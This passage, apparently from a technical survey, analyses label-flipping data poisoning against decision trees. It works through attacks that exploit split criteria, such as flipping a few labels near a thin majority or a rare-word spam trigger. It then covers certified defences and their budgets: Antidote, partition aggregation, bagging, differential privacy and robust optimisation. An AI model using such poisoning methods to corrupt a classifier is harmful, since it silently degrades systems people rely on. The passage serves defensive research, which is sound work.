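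Misclassification impurity also ignores a lone flip in the middle of a region, but its tendency to stop early gives the attacker a new weakness to exploit. Suppose a node has 1,000 examples, 300 of them positive. One split sends 500 examples to the left, including 30 positives, and 500 to the right, including 270 positives. A further test could then separate the right side perfectly, so the finished tree would misclassify only the 30 positives on the left. The attacker relabels 20 of the positives on the right as negative.

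| Criterion | Gain of the split before | Gain after 20 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.115 | 0.097 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.220 | 0.192 |
| Misclassification | 0.040 | 0 |
| Negative exponential, λ = 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.070 |

The flips leave 250 labels of each class on the right, so the split no longer corrects any errors. If the only other candidate is the further test, which also has no misclassification gain at this node, the tree stops and predicts "negative" for everything. It then misclassifies all 300 positives, which is 270 more errors than before the 20 flips. Under the other three criteria, the tree still makes both splits and misclassifies at most 50 examples.

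Only heavy random noise would remove the same gain, because it would have to corrupt far more of the labels on the right. The example depends on a thin majority and a lack of other useful splits, but an attacker who knows the data can look for such nodes. An intermediate λ reduces the danger in this example, but λ = 1, the best setting for heavy random noise, leaves the tree fully exposed to this attack.

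Early stopping can also increase the damage from grouped flips. Suppose the attacker takes the 100 examples with the highest value of some feature in a truly negative region and relabels 70 of them, scattered through the group. Splitting off the group has a positive misclassification gain, but few splits inside it correct many more errors. The tree therefore mostly keeps the group together and predicts the wrong class for most of the other 30 examples too. A Gini tree grown down to single examples would separate the correct labels from the flipped ones and get about 70 of the 100 wrong. Requiring larger leaves has the same drawback as early stopping.

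No criterion discussed here would stop the rare-word attack. The split on "marzipan" removes all the impurity from its node, with a Gini gain of 0.039, a gain of 0.020 under both misclassification impurity and the negative exponential loss with λ = 0.5, and an imprecise gain of 0.130 bits at s = 1. A minimum leaf size of 50 would block the attack under every criterion, because the tree could not isolate the 20 emails, and any permitted leaf that contained them would still be mostly spam.

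## Methods built to withstand chosen label changes

A defence that stops one attack may fail against an attacker with more flips or a better search. A certificate is a proof that changing up to k training labels cannot alter a given prediction, however the attacker chooses them.

### What a certificate proves

Attacks and certificates both bound the smallest number of label flips that can change a prediction. If an attack succeeds with 20 flips, that number is at most 20. A certificate for five flips shows that it is at least six. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the exact number is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The paper therefore computes a lower and an upper bound. In one of its examples, relabelling two training images changes the model's classification of a handwritten digit.

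Computing a certificate doesn't require clean labels. If an attacker changed at most k labels, the original labels are among the labelings the certificate covers, so training on them would have given the same prediction. Honest labeling mistakes don't count toward k, because they are already in the original labels.

A certified prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that ignores its training labels and calls every email legitimate has a certificate for any number of label changes. Many researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate.

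A certificate for one input rules out a targeted attack on that input within the certified number of changes. For an availability attack, counting the inputs without a certificate may overstate the damage, because the flips that change one prediction may not change another. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead compute how many predictions a single set of changes can alter.

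### Following every possible training set at once

The most direct approach leaves the tree-growing algorithm unchanged and works out what it could do on every training set within the budget. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) takes this approach. Its tool, Antidote, uses abstract interpretation instead of building the trees one by one. This technique from program verification replaces exact values with ranges guaranteed to contain them. Antidote follows only the path that the given input takes, since the rest of the tree doesn't affect that prediction.

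Antidote covers an attacker who added examples, so it considers every training set with up to n examples removed. That doesn't cover label flips, because correcting a flipped label means changing an example, not deleting it. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) extended the tool to label flips in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*. If c of the n examples at a node are positive and the budget is k, the positive share must lie in the interval

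[(c − min(k, c))/n, (c + min(k, n − c))/n].

The tool uses these shares to compute an interval for the Gini impurity of each child. It uses those intervals to compute one for the cost of the split, which is the sum of each child's impurity times its number of examples. It discards a split only if the split's lowest possible cost is above the highest possible cost of some other split. Then it sends the input through every remaining split. If the same class wins in every child the input can reach, the tool certifies the prediction.

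Splits A and B of the node with 1,000 examples, 300 of them positive, have Gini costs of 340.0 and 347.9. With a budget of one flip, the interval for A runs from 336.0 to 344.0 and the one for B from 343.9 to 351.9. The intervals overlap slightly, so the tool keeps both splits.

In fact, one flip can't reverse the order. A flip changes the cost of each split by less than 2, so it changes the gap between two splits by less than 4. Closing a gap of 7.9 therefore takes at least two flips, and with these class counts at least five. The intervals are too wide because the calculation allows the flip to be in both children at once.

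Keeping a candidate split that could never be chosen is often harmless. Suppose A and B are the only candidates, the tree stops after one split, and an input falls to the left of A and to the right of B. The left child of A has 50 positives and 450 negatives, and the right child of B has 297 positives and 403 negatives. Both predict "negative", and B's child, which has the smaller margin, needs 53 flips to reach a tie. The prediction is therefore certified for 52 flips, although five may be enough to change the split. An input to the right of A gets no certificate, because that child is already tied.

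Meyer and colleagues tested shallow trees. For each data set, they chose the smallest depth after which another level added no more than one percentage point of accuracy. The last three columns give the percentage of all test predictions, right or wrong, that have a certificate.

| Data set (training examples) | Depth | Accuracy | 0.1% of labels flipped | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption (1,262) | 1 | 76 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
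| COMPAS (4,629) | 1 | 64 | 71.5 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, ones and sevens (13,007) | 2 | 97 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 38.0 |
| Adult Income (32,561) | 2 | 83 | 72.9 | 34.8 | out of memory |

COMPAS contains US records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Meyer and colleagues say its certification rates are low because even the best first split leaves the classes quite mixed. The rates also differ between groups. With 0.4% of the labels flipped, the tool certified 50.4% of the predictions for White women and none for Black people, for whom the same split separates the classes less well.

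A prediction without a certificate may still be safe from attack. Meyer and colleagues took 100 COMPAS inputs and retrained the tree on 10,000 randomly altered training sets. With 1% of the labels flipped, the prediction changed at least once for 15 inputs. Only about 3% of predictions had a certificate at that budget, so the status of roughly four in five was unknown. A search such as Timber's would probably have found more changes than the random trials.

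### Why certificates fade with depth

Deeper trees are much harder to certify. With 0.1% of the COMPAS labels flipped, about four labels, the share of certified predictions falls from 71.5% at depth 1 to 51.5% at depth 2 and 34.0% at depth 3. On Drug Consumption, where 0.1% is one label, the share falls from 94.5% to 83.8% and then 8.5% over the same depths.

Part of this drop reflects a real weakness, because an attacker targeting one input can use all the flips on training examples that follow that input's path. If every split halves the data, a budget of 0.1% of the labels at the root becomes 0.2% one level down and 0.8% three levels down.

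The method itself introduces imprecision. The attacker may need several flips to make the tree choose a different split at the root, but the tool does not subtract them from the number it allows at lower levels. The number of splits to follow also multiplies from level to level. The tool can merge the resulting training sets into one description, which is fast but imprecise. In one example by Drews and colleagues, merging two possibilities raises the number of suspect examples from one to five. The tool can instead keep all the possibilities separate, which takes more time and memory. For trees of depth 3 on black-and-white images of ones and sevens, with up to 64 added examples, this certified 52 of 100 test images, compared with 15 when merging. The average time per image was 0.3 seconds at depth 1 and more than 15 minutes at depth 4.

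This kind of certificate depends on the split criterion, which determines which splits could be chosen. Both tools use Gini impurity, and neither paper compares it with another criterion. The method would also work with any other criterion based on class counts. Under misclassification impurity, a flip changes a split's error count by at most one, so a split that leads by m errors stays ahead if there are fewer than m/2 flips. But ties are common under this criterion, as with A and B, and the tool would have to follow every tied split.

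### Voting over separate parts of the data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into parts that share no examples, train one classifier on each part, and let the classifiers vote. A flipped label affects only the classifier trained on its part, so it changes at most one vote.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote 38 to 12 for "spam". Each flip can at worst turn one vote for spam into a vote for "legitimate". After 12 flips the vote is at least 26 to 24, so the prediction can't change. A thirteenth flip could produce a tie. In general, the certificate covers

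⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t)/2⌋

flips, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The rule that assigns examples to parts must not use the labels. In the general version of the method, as *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes it, an example's part depends on both the example and its label. A flip can then move the example to another part and change two votes, so a vote of 38 to 12 is certified against only six flips. The version that Levine and Feizi designed for label flips assigns examples without using their labels. Because it assumes that the features are trustworthy, each classifier can also learn from the unlabelled features of the whole training set.

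An ordinary random forest has no such bound, because a flipped example enters about 63% of the resamples. If 100 trees vote unanimously, one flip could in principle change about 63 of the votes and reverse the result. In practice, most of those trees would vote as before, but the vote count alone isn't enough to prove it.

Smaller resamples solve this problem. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved certificates for bagging with any learning algorithm in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. A simple version of the argument starts from the probability that a resample of s examples, drawn with replacement from n, contains at least one of k changed examples:

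Δ = 1 − (1 − k/n)ˢ.

Changing k training examples affects only the classifiers whose resamples contain at least one of them. If these classifiers make up a share Δ of the total, the change lowers the winner's share of the vote by at most Δ and raises the runner-up's by at most Δ. The prediction therefore stays the same if the winner leads by more than 2Δ. With resamples of 100 from 10,000 examples, a vote of 76% to 24% tolerates 30 flips. With resamples as large as the training set, Δ is already 63% for a single flip, so even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

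On MNIST, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% when an attacker may change, delete or insert 100 training examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these certificates are probabilistic, because the vote shares can only be estimated from a limited number of resamples. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues replace random resampling with a fixed rule that limits how many classifiers each example can affect. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also uses a fixed rule, under which each small part of the data helps train several classifiers.

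### The price of small parts

Since one flip can change one vote, counting votes can certify an ensemble of N parts against at most N/2 flips. If each part has m examples, the limit is 1/(2m) of the training set. Certifying against flips of 1% of the labels therefore requires parts of at most 50 examples, even if every vote is unanimous. Certifying against 10%, the largest budget in the Timber experiments, requires parts of at most five.

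For most problems, five examples are too few to grow a useful tree. Even splitting the training data into 21 parts, as Anisetti and colleagues did, lowered accuracy somewhat on clean labels, and 21 votes can certify a prediction against at most ten flips.

The proof treats each classifier as a black box, so the split criterion can affect the certificate only through the size of the vote margin. More accurate trees agree more often, which widens the margin. Each tree's root holds only m examples, so the problem of chance gains in small nodes applies from the root down.

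*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* suggests that this drawback may be largely unavoidable. If its conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each part uses the learner that needs the least data. The conjecture concerns data poisoning in general, not only label flips.

### Voters that survive more than one flip

Certifying an ensemble by counting votes means assuming that a single flip can change any classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. For each part's classifier, they calculate how many flips it takes to change its vote to each of the other classes. The ensemble's certificate is one less than the smallest total number of flips that changes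 its prediction.

The second step is simple with two classes. In the earlier vote of 38 to 12, if a tie goes to the runner-up and every classifier in the majority needs three flips to change sides, the attacker must turn 13 classifiers. That takes 39 flips, so the certificate rises from 12 flips to 38. If the classifiers need different numbers of flips, the attacker turns the 13 that need the fewest. With more than two classes, a vote can also go to a third class, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduce the calculation to a form of the knapsack problem that they can solve in polynomial time.

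Large parts become attractive again when more is known about each classifier. The next table gives median certified robustness, the number of flips that half of the correctly classified test images can withstand. The classifiers are very wide neural networks, which the calculation treats as infinitely wide. Strong regularisation limits how closely they fit individual labels.

| Data | Few parts | Many parts |
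|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips with 10 parts | 173 flips with 1,000 parts |
| MNIST | 356 flips with 12 parts | 82 flips with 1,200 parts |

For another kind of wide network, a single model trained on all the data had certificates for some CIFAR-10 images against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the total. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether dividing the data helps when the underlying classifier is robust.

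They did not test trees, and their finding may not carry over. In a strongly regularised network, each label shifts the output only a little, so it takes many flips to change a prediction, whereas one flip in a tree can change a split and the whole branch below it. The calculation for the ensemble would still work for trees, because it needs only a lower bound on the flips that each tree withstands, and the method of Meyer and colleagues provides one. Their results suggest that this would help most with trees of one or two levels. The split criterion would affect the guarantee through the bound for each tree.

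An October 2026 paper, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certifies some predictions on MNIST ones and sevens against changes to up to 3.5% of the training data. The defence adds random noise to the features and labels before training, keeping each true label with probability 0.9 in one set-up. Strong noise hides the attacker's changes, but it also makes each classifier worse and the votes closer. This method, too, has so far been tested on image data and not with decision trees.

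### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy was invented to protect the people whose records are in a data set. A randomised learning algorithm is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, an observer can learn little from the finished model about whether a particular person's record was in the data. For the same reason, a single false record has little effect on the model.

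Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023) use this in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*. If an attacker adds or removes x examples, the probability of each possible tree falls by a factor of at most e^(xε). Expected accuracy is an average over those trees, so

expected accuracy after the attack ≥ e^(−xε) · expected accuracy before it.

Changing a label is equivalent to removing one example and adding another, so k flips count as 2k changes. With ε = 0.01, the accuracy is at least 82% of its original value after 10 flips, 37% after 50, and 14% after 100.

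The PrivaTree algorithm divides each numerical feature into ten bins of equal width and considers only the thresholds between bins. It computes the Gini impurity of each candidate split and chooses one at random, strongly favoring low impurity. It chooses leaf labels similarly, using the class counts. A smaller privacy budget, ε, makes both choices more random. PrivaTree allocates most of this budget to the splits when it has enough data, and otherwise divides it equally between splits and leaves.

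These guarantees come with a large loss of accuracy. At ε = 0.1, trees of depth 4 averaged 64.9% accuracy across the benchmark data sets, compared with 76.2% for ordinary trees of the same depth. At ε = 0.01, the guarantees are stronger but accuracy is even lower.

| Data set, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy before attack | Guaranteed with 0.1% of examples added or removed | With 0.5% | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
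| MagicTelescope | 58.5 | 52.9 | 34.4 | 20.1 |
| House_16H | 56.7 | 51.3 | 33.4 | 19.4 |
| California | 53.3 | 45.4 | 23.5 | 10.2 |
| Covertype | 72.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The classes in these data sets are balanced, so always predicting the same class would give about 50% accuracy. At a budget of 0.1%, the guarantee exceeds this baseline for only three of the 16 numerical data sets, and for none of them if the changes are label flips, which count double. The guarantee is weakest for Covertype because the formula depends on the number of changed examples, not their share, and 0.1% of a data set this large is several hundred examples.

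In practice, private trees can resist poisoning much better than the formula guarantees. Vos and colleagues added copies of handwritten zeros with a small pattern in the corner, labelled as ones, to a training set of 11,200 images. One such image was enough to make an ordinary tree classify nearly all zeros with the pattern as ones. PrivaTree misclassified fewer than 20% of them on average, even when the number of added images was 1% of the training set's size. Accuracy on normal images was 99.6% for the ordinary tree, 95.1% for PrivaTree with ε = 0.1 and 77.7% with ε = 0.01. The private tree with ε = 0.1 is more useful than the one with ε = 0.01, but it has a weaker formal guarantee.

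The formula depends on ε but not on the split criterion. The criterion does affect accuracy, because the algorithm must add enough randomness to hide the largest change that one example can make to the score. In a pure node of 1,000 examples, adding one example of the other class raises Gini impurity by 0.4% of its maximum and entropy by 1.1% of its maximum. A private tree that used entropy would therefore need more randomness for the same ε.

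### Planning for the worst labels

Robust optimisation treats the training labels as uncertain and looks for the model that performs best under the worst possible set of labels, given a limit on how many can change. Bertsimas and colleagues applied it to decision trees and other classifiers in *Robust Classification* (2019). The aim is to train a better tree, not to prove properties of one already trained.

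The effect of a budget of k label flips depends on how a tree's quality is measured. If quality is measured by the number of training errors and the tree is fixed, the worst k flips turn k correct predictions into errors. This adds k errors to every tree with at least k correct predictions, so the ranking of these trees stays the same and planning for wrong labels gains nothing.

With an impurity measure, the flip budget can change which split is chosen. On the original labels, split B has a weighted entropy of 0.713 bits and split A has 0.735, so entropy selects B. The worst ten flips all add positives to the purest child. They raise the entropy to 0.7656 for B and 0.7647 for A, so minimizing the worst case over ten flips selects A. Gini impurity selects A on the original labels, and accounting for ten flips widens A's lead. Worst-case criteria of this kind reduce the advantage of nearly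 pure children, as do the imaginary examples in credal trees.

The split criterion is central to this approach. The calculation limits how bad a split's score can be on altered labels, but it gives no certificate that the tree would choose the same split after the attack or that any prediction would stay the same.

### Certified budgets and attack budgets

The next table gives the main certified results as shares of the training set. The results aren't directly comparable because the data, models and permitted changes differ.

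| Work | Data and model | Permitted changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | MNIST ones and sevens, one tree of depth 2 | 1% of labels | Certificate for 38% of predictions |
| Levine and Feizi | MNIST, partitioned ensemble | Over 500 inserted images (0.8%) | Certificate for at least half of test images |
| Jia and colleagues | MNIST, bagging | 100 examples (0.2%) | 91.1% certified accuracy |
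| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 10 wide networks | 219 labels (0.4%) | Certificate for half of the correct predictions |
| Vos and colleagues | MagicTelescope, one private tree | 0.1% of examples added or removed | Expected accuracy of at least 52.9% |

Timber's attacks changed between 1% and 10% of the labels, and the FLIP backdoor on CIFAR-10 changed 3%. Most of the certified budgets are below 1%, and none of the results for trees would guarantee useful accuracy against an attacker who can change 10% of the labels. The largest certified budgets are for telling images of ones from sevens, an easy task in which a tree with a single split already gets about 96% right.

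Partitioning the training data can protect against small targeted attacks. The rare-word attack relabels only 20 of 10,000 emails. If the defender divides the emails into 100 parts without using their labels and trains one tree on each part, those 20 emails can affect at most 20 trees. A message with the word "marzipan" that the original ensemble would classify as spam by 75 votes to 25 is still classified as spam after the attack, by at least 55 to 45. The defender must get the original margin from trees trained on only 100 emails each, which is plausible for a filter with a few strong signals but doubtful for harder problems.
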